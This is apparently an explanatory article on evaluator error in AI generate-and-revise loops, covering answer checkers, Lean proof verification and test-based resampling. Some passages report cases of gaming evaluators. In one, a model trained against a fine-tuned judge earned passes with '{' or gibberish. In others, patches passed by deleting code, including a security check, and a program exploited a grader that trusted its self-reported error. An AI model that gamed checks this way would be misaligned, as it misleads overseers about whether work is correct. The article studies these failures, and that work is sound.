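# The reliability of automated evaluators in AI generate-and-revise loops

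## How the loop works and what it means for an evaluator to be wrong

In a generate-and-revise loop, an AI system (the generator) writes and revises a draft, and an evaluator checks it. The result of each check determines what happens to the draft next. The draft can be a patch to a program, a solution to a mathematics problem, a translation or a reply to a customer. The evaluator can be another AI system, a simpler program such as a spell-checker, or a person such as a lawyer. Developers build these loops because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often fail at a first attempt and do better at a second if they receive a reliable signal that the first one failed.

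An evaluator can pass a bad draft, which is then released as approved, or fail a good one, which causes needless revision that sometimes ruins the draft. Anyone who relies on its verdicts without checking them needs to know how often each error occurs.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more. The shop charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly £50, and the customer complains. Because of a one-character error, the program tests whether the total is greater than 50 instead of greater than or equal to 50.

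A member of staff gives the complaint to a coding agent, which acts as the generator. It finds the relevant file and writes a patch, the first draft. The evaluator is a suite of three automated tests, which place trial orders of £40, £50 and £60 and compare the delivery charge on each with the charge the shop intends. The first draft alters the wrong line, so the £50 order still incurs a charge and its test fails. The loop sends the draft back with the test's output. The generator writes a second draft, which passes all three tests, and the loop merges it into the shop's live code without anyone having read it.

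So the loop revised the draft once and then accepted it. It could also have escalated, which means passing the draft to a stronger evaluator or to a person. A designer might set it to escalate after five failed drafts or whenever a patch changes the payment system. Revision can mean repair or resampling. In repair, which the loop used here, the generator rewrites the same draft in response to feedback. In resampling, it discards the draft and writes a new one from scratch.

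Evaluators fall into four broad kinds. A fixed rule checks a draft against a condition set in advance, such as whether an answer equals the stored answer or a file stays under a size limit. A software test runs the draft and checks what it does, but only in the situations the test sets up. An AI judge is an AI model that reads a draft or tries it out, then returns a verdict or a score. Developers use one for qualities that nobody can write a rule for, such as whether a web page looks original. A person can do all of this and also ask whether the task made sense, but costs far more per draft.

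*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a loop that uses all four at OpenAI, where a team built a product of about a million lines without writing any of the code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, reproduces a reported bug, writes a fix, operates the application to confirm that the fix works, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code. Rule-checking programs and tests run on the change. Other agents review it, and Codex keeps revising until they are all satisfied. People may review the change too, but they don't have to, and the agent escalates "only when judgment is required". Lopopolo defends the light checking by arguing that agents produce changes much faster than people can read them, and that mistakes are easy to correct afterwards. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes more slowly.

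The loop in Anthropic's tutorial *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) takes only about twenty lines of code. Its evaluator is an AI judge that can answer PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL, but the code checks only for PASS and treats the other two answers the same way. The code doesn't limit the number of rounds or provide a way to refer the work to a person, so the loop ends only when the judge answers PASS.

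### Where the pattern came from

Three papers from the spring of 2023 set the pattern for language models, though researchers had used feedback to improve machine-written text before. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. This raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, from dialogue to making code run faster. In mathematics, GPT-4's score barely rose, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The model could not tell when an answer was wrong, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. With an outside signal of whether the current answer was incorrect, the gains in mathematics grew to more than 5 points.

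In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), one model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model turns the failure into a written lesson for the next try. The evaluator varied by task: exact comparison with a known answer, a second instance of a language model, tests that the model wrote for its own code, or a hand-written rule for household tasks in a text-based simulation. That rule triggered a rethink if the agent repeated an action and got the same result for more than three cycles, or took more than thirty actions.

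*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave the checking step outside tools, such as a search engine for facts and a code interpreter for programs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, ChatGPT answered 32.7% correctly when reasoning step by step. Adding the loop with web search raised this to 40.3%, but the same loop without search reached only 33.1%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the tool. Gou and colleagues concluded that every model they tried was unreliable at validating its own results. The models of 2023 were far weaker than those of 2026, so these scores are little guide to what a current model can do, but the finding that a loop's gains depend on its evaluator has lasted.

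The best-known name for this pattern, "evaluator-optimizer", comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024). One model call writes a response, and another evaluates it and gives feedback. Anthropic recommended the pattern for tasks where the criteria are clear and revision measurably improves the result, such as literary translation. By 2026 the pattern was common, and Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists it among the three that the company sees most often in production. Developers now speak of "loop engineering", and Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026) defines a loop as a "self-correcting feedback cycle" in which an agent acts, tests the result and adjusts until it meets a goal.

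Automated evaluators are already widely used in code review. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, from March 2026, the company's AI reviewer carries out more than one in five code reviews on its site, and over 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. In August, GitHub (2026) extended those automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own Copilot coding agent, so one of the company's AI products can now check another's work.

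Outside software, people still do much of the checking. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of AI agents in use or on trial. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people, 52% on AI judges and 42% on rules, with overlaps. The sample is small and probably leans towards the researchers' own networks. In the paper's interviews, every team that used an AI judge also used human reviewers. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that sample, the experts would never see the wrong drafts that the judge was sure about.

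Work that an evaluator wrongly passes does reach customers. In a 2026 survey by the news outlet VentureBeat, reprinted by Machine Learning Times, half of the organisations had, within a year, released an AI agent or feature that passed their internal evaluations and then failed in front of customers. These evaluations include one-off testing before release as well as checks inside a loop, so the figure is not an error rate for loops. Only 5% of the organisations fully trusted automated evaluation.

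### The two errors

The shop's evaluator was wrong too. The second draft changed the condition to "greater than 49". Orders of £40, £50 and £60 now all get the right delivery charge, so the tests pass, but an order of £49.50 ships free when it should not. This is a false acceptance, because the evaluator passed a wrong draft. The opposite error, a false rejection, is just as easy to produce. If the suite contained an old test that expected a delivery charge at exactly £50, because whoever wrote it had copied the program's behaviour at the time, the correct patch would fail.

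Calling either of these an error requires a way to tell what is correct. The loop usually doesn't have one, because a team that could establish the truth quickly and cheaply would use that method as its evaluator. People therefore assess an evaluator against a reference check, which is slower or more expensive, is independent of the loop, and stands in for the truth. For the shop, it might be an engineer who reads the patch and tries an order of £49.50.

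The choice of reference check also settles what "correct" means, and this can change the count. In the coding example in Anthropic's tutorial, the generator has to write a small data structure with three operations, all of which must run in constant time. The judge calls the first draft's core algorithm "correct and efficient" and sends it back regardless, for want of error handling and documentation. Against a reference check that runs the three operations, this is a false rejection. Against the judge's own instructions, which allow a pass only when it has no further suggestions, the verdict was right. (The rewritten version also refuses to store decimal numbers, which the first version would have accepted.)

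Once a reference check has sorted the drafts into correct and wrong, two rates describe the evaluator:

$$a = \text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong drafts accepted}}{\text{all wrong drafts}}$$

$$r = \text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{correct drafts rejected}}{\text{all correct drafts}}$$

The denominators differ, and much confusion comes from losing track of them. Neither rate depends on how many drafts were correct to begin with.

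A designer can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Many AI judges return a score, and a draft passes if its score meets a threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong drafts through but rejects more correct ones. An engineer at Anthropic built a loop for writing whole applications in which the judge scored several criteria, each with a hard threshold, and a low score on any one sent the work back. Thresholds help only if the scores reflect the quality of the work, and in early runs this judge would find real faults in an application and approve it anyway.

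A single number can summarise the two rates. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, define an evaluator's discrimination as

$$J = 1 - a - r$$

Statisticians call this Youden's J, from a 1950 paper on diagnostic tests. It is the share of correct drafts the evaluator accepts minus the share of wrong drafts it accepts. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1. An evaluator that accepts every draft has a J of 0, and so does one that tosses a coin, because each accepts correct and wrong drafts at the same rate. Their verdicts give no information about whether a draft is correct. A negative J means that the evaluator accepts a larger share of wrong drafts than of correct ones, so reversing its verdicts would be better.

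A false acceptance ends the loop and releases a wrong draft, while a false rejection only leads to another round. Shinn and colleagues therefore preferred false rejections in their system, since the generator might notice that the test was wrong and leave its code alone. But the generator might also break the code. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which the evaluator rejects a valid draft, the repair step damages it, and the evaluator then accepts the damaged version. Extra rounds also give the evaluator more chances to accept a wrong draft.

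### What an acceptance is worth

Someone about to use an accepted draft needs a different figure from either error rate: the share of accepted drafts that are wrong. If $p$ is the share of all drafts that are correct, then

$$\text{error among accepted drafts} = \frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,a + p\,(1-r)}$$

The numerator counts the wrong drafts that the evaluator accepts, and the denominator counts all the drafts it accepts. The formula contains $p$, which depends on the generator and the difficulty of its tasks, not on the evaluator.

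Suppose an evaluator accepts 95% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, so $a$ is 0.10, $r$ is 0.05 and $J$ is 0.85. If 600 of 1,000 drafts are correct, it accepts 570 of the correct drafts and 40 of the 400 wrong ones. The team then moves the same loop to harder problems, where only 200 drafts in 1,000 are correct.

| | 600 of 1,000 drafts correct | 200 of 1,000 drafts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts accepted | 570 | 190 |
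| Wrong drafts accepted | 40 | 80 |
| All accepted drafts | 610 | 270 |
| Error among accepted drafts | 6.6% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy (share of verdicts that were right) | 93% | 91% |

The evaluator hasn't changed, but its acceptances are now wrong nearly one time in three, up from about one in fifteen, because more of the drafts it receives are wrong. It accepts 95% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, so an acceptance divides the odds that a draft is wrong by 9.5. This reduces odds of 2 to 3 to about 1 to 14, but odds of 4 to 1 only fall to 8 to 19, which means 8 wrong drafts are accepted for every 19 correct ones.

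Accuracy, the most often quoted figure, drops by only two points because the evaluator is right about most drafts in both cases. On the harder problems, though, most of its correct verdicts are rejections, which don't help someone who has an accepted draft.

The acceptance rate is a better warning sign. It falls 34 points, from 61% to 27%, while the true share of correct drafts falls 40 points. The ratio of the two falls is 0.85, which is the evaluator's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive this relation for any judge whose error rates stay fixed, and it is their main reason for choosing judges by J. But Wu and colleagues point out that one evaluator can err at different rates on different drafts, so harder problems could easily raise $a$ as well as lower $p$, and the 29.6% would then be too low. Estimating the error rates requires drafts already known to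 be correct or incorrect.

Ranking evaluators by accuracy can also favor the worse one. Collot and colleagues compare two AI judges that looked for violations in 1,000 model responses, 83 of which were violations. One judge was right 90% of the time but missed 36 of the violations, while the other was right 85% of the time and missed 20. Over nine-tenths of the responses were harmless, so a judge could achieve high accuracy by rarely flagging any. The less accurate judge has the higher J, at 0.61 compared with 0.49.

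*Reflexion* contains an early measurement of error among accepted drafts. The model without the loop solved about 80% of the problems in each of two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, so the starting share of correct drafts was nearly the same. Of the programs that passed the model's self-written tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but they compute it over the programs that passed, so it is not the false acceptance rate defined above. The loop raised the score from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, where the tests were more reliable, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP.

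J can also be a poor guide to how often an evaluator's acceptances are wrong. Collot and colleagues wanted to compare models, and for that purpose both kinds of error matter equally. A much stricter evaluator might accept only 40% of correct drafts and 1% of wrong ones. Its J would be 0.39, less than half that of the evaluator in the table. Given 1,000 drafts, of which 600 are correct, it would reject 360 correct drafts, so its accuracy would be 64%, compared with 93% for the evaluator in the table. But it would accept 240 correct drafts and only 4 wrong ones, so 1.6% of its acceptances would be wrong, compared with 6.6% for the evaluator in the table.

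## Fixed rules: matching answers and checking proofs in mathematics

Mathematics already has an evaluator in the form of a short program that compares a final answer with an answer key. It accepts very few wrong drafts but rejects many correct ones.

The prompt tells the generator to put its final answer in a marked box. The checker copies the contents, tidies them with steps such as removing stray spaces or rewriting fractions in a standard form, and compares the result with the answer key. The simplest checkers compare character by character, while better ones test whether two numbers are close enough or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal.

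People write these rules in advance, so the rules can reject correct answers in forms nobody anticipated. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In one, the answer key for an angle is $\pi/4$, and the rule rejected the model's answer of 45°, the same angle in degrees. The other problem asks how many times the diagonals of an $n$-sided polygon cross. The key is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners out of $n$, and the rule rejected the same quantity written out as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. A checker that only matches characters can even fail to match 1/2 with 0.5.

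These checkers work only when someone already knows the answer, so developers use them mainly to test and train models. Most of the studies below concern reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts each problem several times and becomes more likely to produce whatever the checker accepts.

### How often the rules reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four collections and had models answer each one twice. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference check on all 8,000 answers, and two people who labelled a sample of 1,000 agreed with it closely. They then ran three popular checkers on the answers from one of the stronger models. About 99% or more of the answers that each checker accepted were correct. The simplest checker, which mostly matches characters, rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, while the other two, which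 can parse mathematical notation, rejected 7% to 8%. On a separate set of general science questions, the three rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

The false rejection rate was also higher for stronger models, because they solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. If a team measures its checker's false rejection rate on one generator and then switches to a stronger one, the old figure will probably be too low.

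In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined only rejected answers. A model answered each of about 250,000 problems four times, and a widely used checker rejected 226,000 properly boxed answers. Two AI judges reread those and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found that the judges were wrong about one. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer or the key, formatting such as a missing space, and differences of notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

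The 38.5% is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems make about a million answers, so if the checker accepted most of the others, it rejected roughly one correct answer in ten, close to what Huang and colleagues found. The 38.5% still matters to anyone running a loop because it is the share of revisions that would start from a correct answer.

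Small choices in setting up a checker can matter more than the choice of checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors, including an audit in which Xin gave four configurations of widely used checkers the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of them and the strictest 53.8%. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. Xin also found a rare false acceptance, in which one configuration passed any answer that was off by one if the correct answer was 10,000 or more, which is consistent with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand.

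Errors can also come from the answer key. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), engineers who compared several checkers by hand warn that parsing the stored answer can change the expression. Even Math-Verify, the checker they used most, could fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

### Replacing the rule with an AI judge

In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, an AI judge made more errors of both kinds than a fixed rule, even though an AI judge can recognise that 45° and $\pi/4$ are the same angle. On MATH-500, a standard set of problems, the rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. This gives a J of 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the judge. If 600 of 1,000 answers were correct, 21% of the answers the judge accepted would be wrong.

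Judges are more useful as a second check. Huang and colleagues applied the rule first and passed only the answers it rejected to a small reasoning model. Averaged over the four collections, the false rejection rate fell from 7.1% to 3.6%, while the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 0.5% to 1.3%. About a fifth of the rejected answers that the judge accepted were wrong, but it accepted few of them.

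A second reader of this kind can only add acceptances, so it cannot lower the false acceptance rate below that of the rule alone. Xu and colleagues trained a small judge for the same job, and the models they trained with it improved. But Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues did not report how many wrong answers their judge accepted.

Those percentages come from answers that nobody had designed to fool the judge. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small judge to check answers, which made it more accurate on their fixed sample. They then trained a model using the rule followed by this judge. After about 450 rounds of training, the judge's scores jumped, while GPT-4o's scores for the model's answers later fell steeply. The model was answering with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge was accepting them.

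The researchers then tried thirteen kinds of empty or misleading answer on a range of judges. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, accepted 62% of the answers of one kind. The much larger general model Qwen2.5-72B accepted almost none, but the mathematics version of the same size accepted 38% of one kind. The most robust judges gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. One of these, xVerify-3B, accepted at most about 1% of any kind in the main results, and a model trained against it showed no collapse.

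The rates would probably be lower in an ordinary loop, because all of these judges are weak by the standards of late 2026 and a loop that revises one draft a few times explores far fewer possibilities than hundreds of rounds of training. But fine-tuning made this judge both more accurate on the sample and easier to fool, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence that it is hard to fool.

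### A keyword rule that matched the wrong word

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error a rule makes depends on what it looks for. A rule that requires a match with an answer key errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. A rule that looks for a stand-in, such as a word that usually accompanies the thing of interest, gives a positive result whenever the stand-in appears, even if the thing itself is absent.

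Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, describe a rule that searched the logs of SharpInsight, an AI agent that writes business analyses for Chinese-speaking users, for the word 人工 ("human"). Chinese puts no spaces between words, and the same two characters begin 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). Ren and Ahn audited the rule and found that 87% of its hits were the longer term. They replaced the word with phrases and added a list of known false matches, after which the rule had no hits in the log.

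Suppose a team had used the original count to measure how often users asked for a human being. Of every 100 apparent requests, 87 would have been mentions of AI, and the corrected rule suggests that the other 13 weren't requests either. The metric would have gone up whenever AI was in the news, and a team trying to bring it down would have been changing its agent for no reason. (A count of zero could also mean that the new phrases are too narrow. Reading a sample of messages would settle that.)

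Ren and Ahn's rules for spotting failed runs had the opposite fault. Every failure they flagged was real, but they caught only 33% of the failures in the audit's reference data. A loop that accepted everything such rules didn't flag would have a false acceptance rate of 67%.

Rules that check numbers can also accept work that only appears correct. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built automatic graders for a set of difficult programming tasks and found 28 defects in them. Of these, 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two caused wrong work to be accepted. In 27 of the 28 cases, the researchers had first blamed the AI model. One grader was meant to test a fluid simulator but relied on an error figure that the submission itself reported. A 134-line program with no simulation grid set that figure to zero, and it passed in full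 once the researchers renamed one of its outputs.

### What a proof checker establishes

An answer checker compares only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning still passes. In research mathematics, the result is often a proof, with no number to compare. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that a computer generally does it.

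Lean is a programming language for checking proofs. An author writes the definitions, theorem statement and proof as code, which compiles only if every step follows. If the code compiles, the proof almost certainly supports the formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the sentence in the paper.

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how far to trust proofs checked in Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. The post gives two lines of Lean that appear to state this for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. It still compiles because a statement can be well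 formed without being true.

Someone would notice this mistake, because no proof of a false statement can compile. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five collections of Lean problems, and Gupta and Joshi's summary of the audit reports 4,833 findings, including empty statements and statements that nobody could prove.

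Formal proof checking can lose much of its benefit when an AI system also writes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi report on JURY-RL, a method in which a model translates an answer into Lean before proving it. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with roughly 1% for plain answer matching in the study by Huang and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems. Lean had checked the proofs, so most of the errors probably came from the translation.

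### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Less than a day later it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project notes that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code but the three withdrawn ones did not, and it attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. The release contained no formal proof of those three results for Lean to check, so the errors were not a failure of Lean.

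The withdrawals are also weak evidence in Lean's favour. More than half the manuscripts had no code, so three random errors would all have fallen in that group about one time in six. The three papers were also withdrawn over the same sign error, which makes them closer to one event than to three. A better reason to trust the checked results is that a wrong sign in a Lean proof normally leaves a step that won't compile.

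But compiled code doesn't always cover the whole paper. Of the release's 290 theorems with Lean code, the Xena Project counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open in algebra since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which the post calls an impressive result in itself.

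In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said only that it was sharing formalisations of "many of the proofs" and would add more. But a loop that accepted a paper whenever its code compiled would have accepted all 38. Those acceptances would be unsupported, though the main theorems may well be true.

A later release had a similar gap. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, the structure that makes calculus possible. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which goes beyond the theorem Lean checked.

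Even when the formal and written statements match, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, an AI system starts with a correct formal statement and turns a written proof into code until something compiles. In the second, the system has to translate every definition and step of the text faithfully. Success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the system can change the argument along the way. Bastounis and colleagues show that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, where the Lean and written proofs do not correspond.

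They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This result concerns all possible mathematical texts and doesn't prevent an expert from reading a particular statement correctly. The mismatch also doesn't undermine the Navier–Stokes theorem, which stands if its formal statement is right. It does affect people who want to learn from the written proof or build on its steps, because a manuscript could contain a sign error like the one in October even if the accompanying Lean code compiles.

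### Reading the statement and trusting the software

How much work it takes to read the formal statement depends on the theorem. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The proof is 13 million lines long, and people wrote only the one line of Lean that states the theorem. A mathematician can check that line and the elementary definitions it uses, and let Lean check the rest.

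The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is far harder to check in this way. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026, but to be sure what Axiom's statement means, a reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI systems wrote. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the list wrong and the statement unprovable, but it is weaker evidence than a careful reading of the definitions.

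Somebody also has to run the code, which can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Fermat proof, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and compiling the proof took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code could also assume something it ought to prove. Lean lets authors add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof, and its keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. Searching the code for both is routine, and a loop that relies on Lean should do it every time.

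Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in all stable versions up to 4.33.1 that let a tiny piece of code pass as a proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed it. One precaution is to run a proof through a second kernel (the core program that checks proofs), because two kernels are less likely to share a bug.

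Checking a proof with a second kernel does not catch errors in the text that describes the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit, prompted by the Xena Project's post, of the 26 Lean files behind that website's pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

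## Drawing new code until it passes the tests

A test suite covers only some situations, so a loop that resamples until a program passes can stop at one that does not do the task correctly. Researchers encountered this problem years before language models could write useful code.

### Patches that passed by deleting code

GenProg was an early system for repairing programs automatically. It started from a program with a bug and a test suite in which at least one test failed because of the bug. It made random edits, recombined the versions that passed the most tests, and stopped when a version passed them all. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

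Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the tests on the 414 patches that GenProg had reported. Only 110 gave the right output on the test suite's inputs, and only 5 of those were correct. These fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

The other 304 patches passed because of faults in the test harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and ignored its output. For the PHP programming language, the harness used the patched copy of PHP to run the script that checked the patch, so a patch that made PHP crash could pass.

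The 105 wrong patches that really did pass did so because the tests were weak. Of the 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to deleting code or making the program return or exit early. Typically only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature also removed the failure. Some patches left a program unable to do ordinary work such as decompressing files. In libtiff, patches deleted a badly written check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It correctly fixed 3 of the 105 bugs, one more than GenProg.

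GenProg's method was close to resampling. For most of the bugs, the broken program failed only one test, so a nearly correct patch scored no better than a useless one. Qi and colleagues argue that a search with so little guidance easily becomes random.

They then repaired the harness, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely produce a correct patch. A later system, SPR, could have produced correct patches for 20 of the bugs, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches.

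*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of SPR and a related system in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the system accepted an early passing patch, widening the range of edits led to fewer correct repairs.

### Why more attempts don't make accepted answers more reliable

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that language models face a similar limit. The evaluator's false acceptances cap the share of passing programs that are correct, no matter how many programs the model draws.

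Suppose that each draft has the same chance $p$ of being correct, independently of the others. (Repair breaks this assumption, because each draft then depends on the one before.) With false acceptance rate $a$ and false rejection rate $r$, the chance that the evaluator accepts any one draft is

$$q = p(1-r) + (1-p)a$$

The first term covers correct drafts and the second covers wrong ones. The loop reaches attempt $k$ only if it has rejected the previous $k-1$ drafts, which has probability $(1-q)^{k-1}$. Adding up the chances over $n$ attempts gives

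$$P(\text{correct draft returned}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{q}\left[1-(1-q)^n\right]$$

$$P(\text{wrong draft returned}) = \frac{(1-p)a}{q}\left[1-(1-q)^n\right]$$

The square bracket is the chance that the loop has returned anything at all. It appears in both lines, so it cancels out of the share of returned drafts that are correct:

$$\text{share correct among returned drafts} = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)a}$$

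The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so extra attempts produce more accepted drafts without changing the share of them that are correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula and calls this share the precision ceiling.

The table below applies this to the evaluator from the earlier worked example, which accepts 95% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. It covers the harder problems, where 20% of drafts are correct.

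| Attempts allowed | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing returned | Wrong share of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 18.1% | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 67.3% | 28.4% | 4.3% | 29.6% |
| No limit | 70.4% | 29.6% | 0% | 29.6% |

With ten attempts instead of one, the loop solves many more tasks, but it also returns a wrong answer on 28% of all tasks instead of 8%. A dashboard that shows only acceptances would show the rise in accepted tasks from 27% to 96% but not the rise in wrong answers. If the team passes every task without an accepted draft to a person, that person sees 73 out of 100 tasks when the loop has one attempt and only 4 when it has ten. Of the 69 tasks that no longer reach a person, about 20 now have a wrong answer marked as approved.

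Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Each attempt in this example is 2.4 times as likely to return a correct answer as a wrong one. Ignoring the cost of computing, another attempt is always worth making if a wrong answer does less than 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If it does more, even the first attempt is a mistake. This assumes that every task is equally hard.

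### Why the later attempts are worse

Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, solved problems from the MATH mathematics collection 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

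A loop that stops at the first acceptance finishes most of the easy tasks early, so its later attempts go mainly to hard tasks. On hard tasks, the generator writes few correct drafts, but the evaluator still accepts some of the wrong ones.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of task, using figures they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. In the model, 58% of the tasks are easy, and 87% of the drafts for them are correct. The rest are hard, and only 13% of their drafts are correct. The tests accept every correct draft and a quarter of the wrong ones.

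On the first attempt, the loop returns a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time. If the tests reject that draft, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%. A second attempt then has a 26% chance of returning a correct program and a 19% chance of returning a wrong one. By the third attempt, a wrong program (21%) is more likely than a correct one (15%). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts.

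The full experiment used exercises from HumanEval and MBPP. Their original tests were the evaluator, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ were the reference check. The researchers drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, using models from 2024 or earlier, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o.

Many of the wrong programs that passed had ordinary bugs. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a model wrote a function that also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the function passed. Another program, meant to sort a list of number words, dropped any repeats.

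To find the best limit on attempts on HumanEval, the researchers awarded one point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one, and gave zero if no program passed the tests. They ignored the cost of computing. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. When the penalty was low, some models, including the Code Llama family, did better with many more attempts, and the researchers could not explain why.

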